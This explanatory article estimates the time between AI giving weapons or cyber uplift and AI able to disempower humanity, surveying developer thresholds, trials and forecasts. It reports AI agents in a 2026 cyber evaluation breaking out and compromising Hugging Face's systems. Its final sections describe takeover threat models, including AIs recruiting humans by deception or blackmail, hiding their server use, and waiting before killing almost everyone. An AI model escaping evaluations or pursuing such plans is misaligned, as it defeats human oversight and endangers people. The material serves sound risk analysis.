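# Estimates of the time between AI that enables mass harm and AI that could disempower humanity

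## The two thresholds and the time between them

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) deals with two broad kinds of catastrophe. In one, a person or group uses AI as a tool to kill large numbers of people or to wreck systems that many people depend on. In the other, AI systems, or a few people who command them, take power from the rest of humanity and keep it. These require different levels of ability. A model that can coach an amateur through making a pathogen may be very bad at running a country. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, warn that dangerous skills in hacking or biology may arrive before general human-level AI, however it is defined. Forecasters have mostly addressed only indirectly how much time would then remain before AI could take power.

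The *harm threshold* is the point at which AI gives serious weapons or cyber uplift, meaning that it lets a person cause much more mass harm than they could with other available tools, such as a library or a search engine. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives the examples of AI that helps a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

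The *takeover threshold* is the point at which AI could disempower humanity if it, or those directing it, tried. For example, a company's AI systems might do nearly all of its research, run and guard its data centres, and beat every government's experts at hacking and strategy. AI would be past the threshold if no state could switch those systems off or regain control of them if they stopped obeying. This would be true even if they kept obeying for decades, because the definition concerns what they could do.

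*The interval* is the calendar time from the harm threshold to the takeover threshold. If AI first gave a novice serious help with smallpox in January 2027, and could first have overpowered humanity in January 2030, the interval would be three years. Each threshold has several competing definitions, which account for much of the disagreement about the interval's length.

### Takeoff and effective compute

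Most quantitative work on the pace of advanced AI concerns *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from strong but below human level to far above it. The start and end points differ from model to model. Sarma and colleagues use the word for the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) starts earlier, at the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. Gan's takeoff ends at top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A "two-year takeoff" may therefore cover different stretches of progress in different papers.

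Many models use *effective compute* to place milestones on a common scale. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. Developers can increase it with more chips or longer training. They can also find better algorithms and data, which let them reach the same ability with less compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A developer who uses ten times the compute, with algorithms and data that are three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

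Because these numbers grow so fast, researchers count them in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and two OOMs are a factor of a hundred. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 0.7 OOMs a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The newsletter essay's best guess for software is a tenfold gain a year, or 1 OOM. Multiplying the two gains means adding their OOMs, which gives about 1.7 OOMs, or a fiftyfold rise in effective compute each year.

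The software figure is uncertain. The essay gives it an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold a year, which would put the combined growth anywhere from 1.0 to 2.4 OOMs. The same invention can also be worth more OOMs to a developer with more chips, which a single figure for effective compute does not capture. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

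### The mapping problem

None of these models has "AI can help a novice make smallpox" or "AI could overpower humanity" as a milestone. One compute-centric model measures the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% of them. AI could reach the harm threshold well before the 20% mark, because serious help with a cyberattack draws on a narrow group of skills, which AI may master while it still fails at most office work. AI might be able to take power before the 100% mark, or it might need more than cognitive skill, such as factories and power stations that run without human labour.

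An estimate of the interval thus needs two mappings, one from each threshold to a position on the model's scale, as well as a speed. With positions in OOMs of effective compute and a constant speed, the arithmetic is short:

interval = (position of takeover threshold − position of harm threshold) ÷ OOMs gained per year

If the thresholds were 3 OOMs apart, a figure chosen only for illustration, the interval would be about 21 months at 1.7 OOMs a year, three years at the slow end of the range above, and 15 months at the fast end. A more cautious forecaster who assumed the same 1.7 OOMs a year but placed the takeover threshold 2 OOMs higher would get an interval of almost three years. At that speed, each OOM of disagreement over where a threshold lies changes the interval by about seven months.

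A constant speed is a simplification. If AI speeds up AI research, later OOMs take less time than earlier ones, and the placement of a threshold matters even more. In Gan's model, which assumes an 18-month takeoff, capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI and reaches one half only after about 15 months. Placing the harm threshold at 0 and the takeover threshold at 1 gives an interval of 18 months. Moving the harm threshold to one half shortens the interval to about 3 months. If the harm threshold comes before the Automated Coder, which seems likely for cyberattacks, the interval is longer than the 18 months the model covers.

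Wording alone can shift forecast dates by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound similar. Agreeing on definitions would not end the disagreement, though. The RAND reviewers add that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

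### Three places to start the clock

The harm threshold also has more than one possible date, because an ability can exist before the people who would misuse it have access to it. It first exists in a laboratory, usually at the company that developed the model. The company may then release the model to selected customers or to the public in a way that lets it control access and watch for misuse. Finally, the ability becomes widely available, for example when a developer publishes an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with the hardware can run it.

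In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

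Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells rival models with stricter safeguards. But other measurements of the lag are similar. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, which would be a little before Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version of GLM, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

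An ability can be more or less widely held, since a large open-weight model still needs powerful hardware. Toner observes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. The cost of any *fixed* ability keeps falling, even while the cost of the most advanced model rises. Toner calls the time between an ability's appearance at the frontier and wide access to it an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) likewise describes the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors as crucial for building society's resilience.

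Measuring the interval from open release instead of from the ability's first appearance in a laboratory shortens it by roughly half a year at recent lags. That hardly matters if the interval is four years, but it halves an interval of one year. If takeoff were faster than diffusion, AI could cross the takeover threshold before the lesser ability to cause mass harm had reached the public, since AI systems inside a company, or the people in charge of them, could attempt a takeover before release. Below, the harm threshold means the date when the ability first exists in a laboratory, unless the text names a later one.

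### Why the length matters

A long interval could be good or bad, depending on how danger accumulates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a particular state. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of a strike by an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because exposure lasts longer. A step risk comes from the move into a new state, and generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

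Gan applies the distinction to AI. Hazard here means the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened already. *State hazard* comes from continuing to run a model of fixed ability, so it builds up month by month. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a stronger model, which may behave in ways nobody has seen before, so it grows with the capability gained. The probability of a catastrophe over a period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards.

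In Gan's example, the hazard is 1% a month. Over a year, H is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. Over four years at the same rate, H is 0.48 and the probability is about 38%, which is below 48% because the hazard applies only while the catastrophe has not yet happened. So if misuse brought a steady hazard of 1% a month from the harm threshold onwards, the risk of catastrophe before AI could attempt a takeover would be more than three times as high with four years between the thresholds as with one.

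The 1% monthly rate is illustrative, and nobody has measured the true rate. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 1% a month as an example of a cap on the existential risk each company may impose. The figure is therefore a proposal for what regulators might tolerate, not evidence of the actual risk. Gan also uses "catastrophe" to mean a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, so the formula can be applied to misuse, but its calibration does not carry over.

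The hazard would also change over time. Infrastructure operators can lower it by reworking their cybersecurity, and governments can help by having synthetic DNA orders screened, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner. Toner, who disclaims expertise in both fields, offers such measures only as a sketch of how to use the buffer period. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual pace cuts the hazard at any given capability to about 36% of its previous level. Defences against misuse might improve faster or slower than that. Meanwhile, the hazard rises as models get stronger and copies spread, and a company cannot recall an open-weight model, though it can withdraw one it hosts. The table applies the same formula to four possible paths for the hazard, each starting at 1% a month.

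| Path of the monthly hazard | Risk over 1 year | Over 2 years | Over 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Halves every two years | 10% | 16% | 23% |
| Falls to 0.36 of its level every year | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Doubles every year | 16% | 41% | 93% |

If defences improve as quickly as in the third row, nearly all the danger falls in the first two years, so a longer interval adds little. But the total danger depends almost entirely on the interval's length if the hazard doubles every year.

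Stretching the same gain in capability over more months increases state hazard but leaves step hazard unchanged. At full speed, Gan's baseline scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39, split equally between state and step hazard. If takeoff lasted twice as long and safety knowledge at each capability level stayed the same, state hazard would double, step hazard would not change, and the probability of catastrophe would rise to about 88%. But extra months also allow more safety research, and in the model safety knowledge scales down both hazards at every later capability level. A slower approach to the takeover threshold can therefore lower the total risk if the added knowledge reduces hazard by more than the added time increases it.

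## When AI counts as giving serious weapons or cyber uplift

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for rating its models' dangerous abilities, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers disagree more about what AI must contribute to such harm to count as having enabled it.

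Under the most cautious definition, a model crosses the harm threshold when its developer can no longer rule out that it would give a novice meaningful help. A stricter definition requires a controlled trial to have measured that help. Another requires that a novice could build a working weapon with AI, and the most demanding requires that AI enable threats beyond what experts could make without it.

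AI might not meet these definitions in that order. Some differ in how strong the evidence must be ("cannot rule out" or "measured in a trial"), and others in what AI must be able to do, such as how far it can take a novice or whether the weapon is new. AI might help a team of experts invent a pathogen before it can coach a beginner through making a known one, because the experts already know how to work in a laboratory.

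### How developers word their thresholds

Developers use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic says it introduces stricter protection against misuse and theft of a model once the model exceeds a certain level of ability. OpenAI defines two levels: High, for abilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for chemical and biological weapons, with CB-1 for weapons that people have made before and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines its levels by how much additional harm to expect.

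The table shortens the wording. The CB-1 entry follows *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. The CB-2 entry follows MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's later assessments.

| Threshold | What the AI must be able to do | Date of wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | Help someone with basic technical training enough that they can create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | April 2025 |
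| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with, say, a science degree to get and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | In use by April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | September 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production cycle of a known or new one with no human involved | April 2025 |
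| Anthropic, CB-2 | Let a well-resourced team do without the very specialised experts that a novel weapon requires | Revised May 2026 |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-secured targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-secured critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | April 2025 |
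| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | September 2025 |

OpenAI's biology threshold is easier to reach than it looks because its baseline is 2021. Experiments usually compare people who have a chatbot with people who have today's internet, which is more helpful than the internet of 2021. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's definition and still show no benefit in a trial. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which depends on the model's ability, how many people would try and how good the defences are, so the same model could be over the threshold in one year and under it in another.

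Read literally, High in biology requires that a model's help enable a novice to create the threat from start to finish. In practice, OpenAI applies the label as soon as its tests leave serious doubt about whether a model meets that standard. The date when a model "reached High" may therefore be well before a novice could succeed.

Getting a date from any of these definitions takes a good deal of judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of 12 companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

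Companies also change the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, saying it wanted to track the threat of concern more closely. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only whether AI can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways it might help. By July Anthropic had issued another version of the whole policy, and in August OpenAI was rewriting its own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If a forecaster ties the harm threshold to a company's current wording, a revision can move the start date even when the models haven't changed.

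### Known biological weapons

Both companies first acted on the most cautious definition. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model was over the threshold for helping novices, as it had for every earlier model, but it had not established that the model was over the threshold.

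Part of the evidence came from a small trial that Anthropic described in the model's system card, the safety report released with it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. OpenAI took the same step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as having High capability in biology. It also lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

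Experts had expected such abilities much later. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. It asked when AI would match a team of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Most expected this after 2030. The institute then had the comparison run and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, within months of the survey, already matched the team.

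In the same study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level on the test. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the risk was already five times as high as the experts thought. This holds only if a model that can answer virologists' questions can also help people with laboratory work, which the test does not measure.

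*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted a series of tasks that together model reverse genetics, a way of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had access to AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had the internet alone. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

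With only nine successes among 153 people, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. The researchers found hints of a smaller effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, it is plausible that AI gave no benefit.

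AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes a study in which novices worked through eight sets of biology tasks relevant to weapons. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Earlier studies had found much smaller effects. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

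Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these estimates directly, since the studies measured different things. Still, the overall pattern suggests that by 2025 AI had become very useful for knowledge and planning, while hands-on work remained hard. That work requires what laboratory workers call *tacit knowledge*, skills they learn by practice and seldom write down. The main dispute is whether AI can supply it. One analysis cited in the review argues that researchers have overstated this barrier and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA, though a novice might still fail with accurate guidance.

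Anthropic was in doubt at the time of those trials, but in April 2026 it judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *CB Threat Models*, because the model could give specific information that saved even experts a lot of time. The company still rated the catastrophic risk with its safeguards in place as "very low but not negligible".

OpenAI still describes its own rating as precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and practical knowledge. Astra passed OpenAI's warning level on three. It answered 56% of the virology questions correctly, compared with an average of 22% for 36 human experts. It passed the 80% warning level on a test of tacit knowledge only because OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, to avoid underestimating the model; it otherwise scored 63%. OpenAI adds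 that further laboratory trials could overturn the High rating. Such trials take months to run and report, so the models they test are no longer the strongest by the time the results appear.

### New biological threats

OpenAI and Anthropic have both concluded that their models fall short of the more demanding definition. OpenAI tested Astra for Critical ability with four prediction tasks, most of them using unpublished laboratory data, as a proxy for designing new pathogens. Astra scored below the warning level on all four. It scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, where the warning level was 0.60. A version of the model that does not refuse requests scored 0.45 on predicting which animal cells a set of bat coronaviruses could enter, where the warning level was 0.75.

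These warning levels are provisional. OpenAI set most of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that setting them is difficult. Comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, may be more informative. Astra did about as well on two of the four tasks, although it was much better at hacking. Progress towards new biological threats may be slower than towards new cyberattacks, in which case the two need separate start dates.

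Anthropic has sounded less certain. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but found the question much less clear than before. It reached the same verdict on a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, and wrote that it held this view "with some uncertainty". In its review of the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

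AI models other than chatbots could also reach this threshold. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA instead of ordinary text, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the resulting viruses worked. The reviewers know of no published case of anyone using an AI design to make and test a new pathogen that infects humans. They point out that a dangerous one would also need traits that a working genome does not guarantee, such as efficient spread and the ability to evade the immune system.

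### Cyberattacks

Developers moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity within a year. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. A forecaster relying on the trend alone would have expected this level of exploitation in about November 2026 instead of April. That error is small compared with the one in the biology survey, but it would matter if the whole interval were only a year or two long.

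On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates that conclusion to the night before. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, was weak evidence because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled.

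OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it built working attacks on a browser and an operating system that both had extra protection against intruders.

On 1 December, the UK's AISI provided outside evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reported that both models had compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had secured the network without planting a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. As recently as April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended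 test network.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' safeguards and had nobody defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company might notice the intrusion and cut it off. Still, the result shows that the need for skilled human labour no longer makes such an attack scarce or expensive, at least where nobody is watching. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both models.

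OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a positive judgment on cyber. In biology, it was still calling its High rating a precaution more than a year after first applying it. The likely reason is that testers can try a cyberattack on a copy of the real target, such as the latest version of a browser, but can't ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. The date when AI crosses a biological threshold will probably stay vague as long as testers have to infer how much AI helps from quizzes and harmless substitutes.

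Whether a cyber threshold should mark the start of the interval depends on how much harm counts as mass harm. Anthropic leaves cyber out of its core catastrophic threat models, apparently because it does not consider cyberattacks catastrophic enough on their own. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd. OpenAI's Critical level does seem to qualify as mass harm, since the company describes the danger as a catastrophe caused by a lone actor who hacks military or industrial systems. Its High level fits less well because it covers automating attacks that already happen, which could be very costly without killing anyone.

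### How long the first developers keep a capability to themselves

All these dates refer to a company's own models. For cyber, the open-weight lags that AISI and Barry report give some idea of when outsiders get the same ability without restrictions. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, which was out by September 2026, performed about as well as closed models from February or March. OpenAI's first High model dates from February, so Toner's adaptation buffer lasted roughly seven months for High cyber ability. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027.

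A developer can try to lengthen the buffer by leaving dangerous material out of training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, removing material on cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement, probably because much of hacking skill is general programming and reasoning skill.

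Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November. A month later, the model led other open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). So even the leading open-weight model, whose developer gave up some performance for safety, is far better at hacking than the one before it.

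Filtering training data might work better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, but anyone with the weights can train the model further. Chan and colleagues report that Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, and that other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training it on such viruses.

A company that hosts its own model has more options for limiting misuse. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all questions about biology blocked because it feared that skilled attackers would disguise their requests as ordinary research. It has also committed to keeping at least ASL-3 protections on models over its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. With such measures in place, the release of a closed model gives most people fairly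 little of its dangerous ability, so the date when an open-weight model reaches that ability is a better starting point for estimates based on public access. However, the measured lags between closed and open-weight models come from tests of hacking and general ability, so extending them to biology involves some guesswork.

### Whether tests overstate the danger

Sceptics object that success on a benchmark is a poor guide to real harm, and the biology trials give them a strong case. AI had matched top virologists on written questions by April 2025, but that summer it did not measurably help novices finish a laboratory workflow. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, avoid the police and release the weapon effectively. Chan and colleagues conclude that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and remain limited by their own skills. On this view, the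 danger begins later than the precautionary dates of 2025, which mark when companies started to worry.

One reply is that the trials tested the wrong people. Someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a novice, since they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. An organised group can combine its members' skills and turn information into action. The trials also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. OpenAI regards its own evaluations as a lower bound on what its models can do, because longer runs, further training or better software around the model could reveal abilities its testers missed.

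The objection has less force in cybersecurity, because testing an attack and carrying one out are much the same activity. During one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents broke out of the exercise and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human attacker had directed the agents at Hugging Face, and the harm fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI states that Astra, the model it rates as Critical, was not involved, so a different model carried out the break-in.

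The objection therefore justifies a later start date for biology than the precautionary one, though not a precise date, and gives little reason to change the date for cyber. The right date also depends on its purpose. An estimate of when state hazard began to build up should not wait for proof, since the risk exists whether or not anyone has measured it.

### Candidate start dates

The dates below refer to a developer's own models unless the entry mentions open weights.

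- May 2025: a developer cannot rule out that its model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Anthropic reached this point with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI followed in July.
- Between May 2025 and early 2026: a controlled trial measures substantial help, if written plans and computer tasks count. The 153-person trial did not show it for laboratory work.
- February 2026: AI removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, which is OpenAI's High level.
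- April 2026: a developer judges that its model probably does give novices significant help with known biological or chemical weapons. The same model, Mythos Preview, brought the jump in exploiting software flaws.
- August or September 2026: AI can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-secured systems without human guidance, which is OpenAI's Critical level. The earlier month is when OpenAI could not rule this out, and the later one is when it reached a positive judgment.
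- About September 2026: an open-weight model has cyber abilities close to those of the first High model.
- Not yet shown: a novice with AI can complete a biological weapon from start to finish.
- Not yet reached, in the judgment of OpenAI and Anthropic: AI enables biological threats beyond what experts could make without it.

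## When AI counts as able to disempower humanity

Definitions of the takeover threshold rest on arguments about what AI would need to win, because nobody can run a trial takeover of the world the way testers can let a model attack a copy of a real browser. The least demanding definition requires only human-level skill, as long as there are very many copies. Other definitions require AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, or far exceeds them, or could survive without people. The most demanding definition requires that the whole supply chain behind AI would run better without human help than with it.

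All of these describe what AI could do, whether or not it would. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the two questions in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. An AI that chooses to attempt a takeover must be able to make a plan and stick to it, and must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. Its incentives must also favour the attempt, which depends on how content it would be with its best peaceful option, how much it would value being in charge, how much it dislikes the steps needed to take over, how likely it thinks success is, and how much it would mind failing. Of these incentives, only the chance of success is relevant to the takeover threshold.

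That leaves open how likely success must be. In a later essay, Carlsmith distinguishes "easy" power-seeking, which is highly likely to succeed, from attempts with only a non-trivial chance of success. A forecaster who accepts a one-in-ten chance of success as enough will date the threshold earlier than one who requires near certainty.

It is also unclear how much people must lose to count as disempowered. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "disempowerment" for several losses. Domination means that AI has illegitimate power over people, incapacitation means that people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement means that humanity has lost its influence over where civilisation goes. One of these losses can happen without another. For example, AI that controlled the rest of the galaxy but left Earth alone would disenfranchise humanity without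 incapacitating anyone. Bales concludes that the most radical forms would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is still speculative.

### Very many copies of a human-level AI

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He uses "defeat" to mean that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

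His argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. He uses estimates of computing requirements from an earlier report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each on the computing power that trained the system. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

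Because people could switch off the servers, Karnofsky thinks that AIs would first need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might recruit humans to buy the property in their own names, through payment, deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment later. They might also disguise their use of a company's servers as ordinary work. This is the weakest part of the case, since it requires a huge number of AIs to conspire without anyone stopping them in time. Karnofsky calls the details speculative and puts more weight on the size of the AI population.

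That size depends on when human-level AI arrives. Karnofsky notes that his numbers would be larger if it arrived later, so they should be smaller if it arrived earlier. If better algorithms brought human-level AI by 2030, the developer would have fewer chips to run copies on, although each copy might need less computing power because of the same algorithms.

### TED-AI and superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones, defines two higher levels. The lower is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), the end point of Gan's takeoff. Such an AI is at least as good as the best humans at almost every kind of mental work. To qualify, an AI dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need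 not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's computing power for AI.

TED-AI is therefore more skilled than Karnofsky's AI but may be much less numerous. The American workforce is about 170 million people, so a tenth of its remote jobs is well under 17 million, compared with Karnofsky's several hundred million.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, ASI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best human were 4 standard deviations above the median, ASI would have to be 8 above the best human, or 12 above the median. The median professional is a hypothetical person who would rank in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the US college admissions test, had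 trained for the profession. No human has ever scored 12 standard deviations above the median at anything, so there is nothing to calibrate a test for ASI against. The forecasters describe their conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough.

Both definitions concern remote work, so AI could meet either while people still ran every mine, power station and army. TED-AI is a reasonable threshold for someone who thinks that hacking, persuasion and planning are enough for AI to take over. ASI is a safer choice of threshold, since it might also invent weapons that are quick to build and that human armies could not resist. In the group's simulations, the time from fully automated AI research to ASI can be months, or much longer if progress stalls.

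Superintelligent AI might wait before acting against humanity. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, the forecaster Eli Lifland discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Superintelligence arrives in 2027, and robots begin to build more robots on a huge scale in 2028. The AIs wait until 2030 to kill almost everyone because, Lifland explains, they are in no rush and first make sure they could survive on their own. By then they already control nearly everything, although people may still formally approve their decisions. The dates are only illustrative, but in this scenario the threshold could fall anywhere from 2027 to 2030, depending on whether it requires superintelligence, an automated economy or the ability to survive without people.

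### AI that could survive without people

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposes a milestone that also covers the physical world. She calls AI self-sufficient if AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. More efficient software could let the AI population grow for a while on existing hardware, but further growth would eventually require more machines.

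AI is not self-sufficient if it still relies on people for essential work that it could do itself. Suppose AI could run the power grid by operating robots, but people were still doing the work. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the power failed. Cotra expects the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to close quickly, because AI companies and their suppliers would want to automate as soon as they could. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

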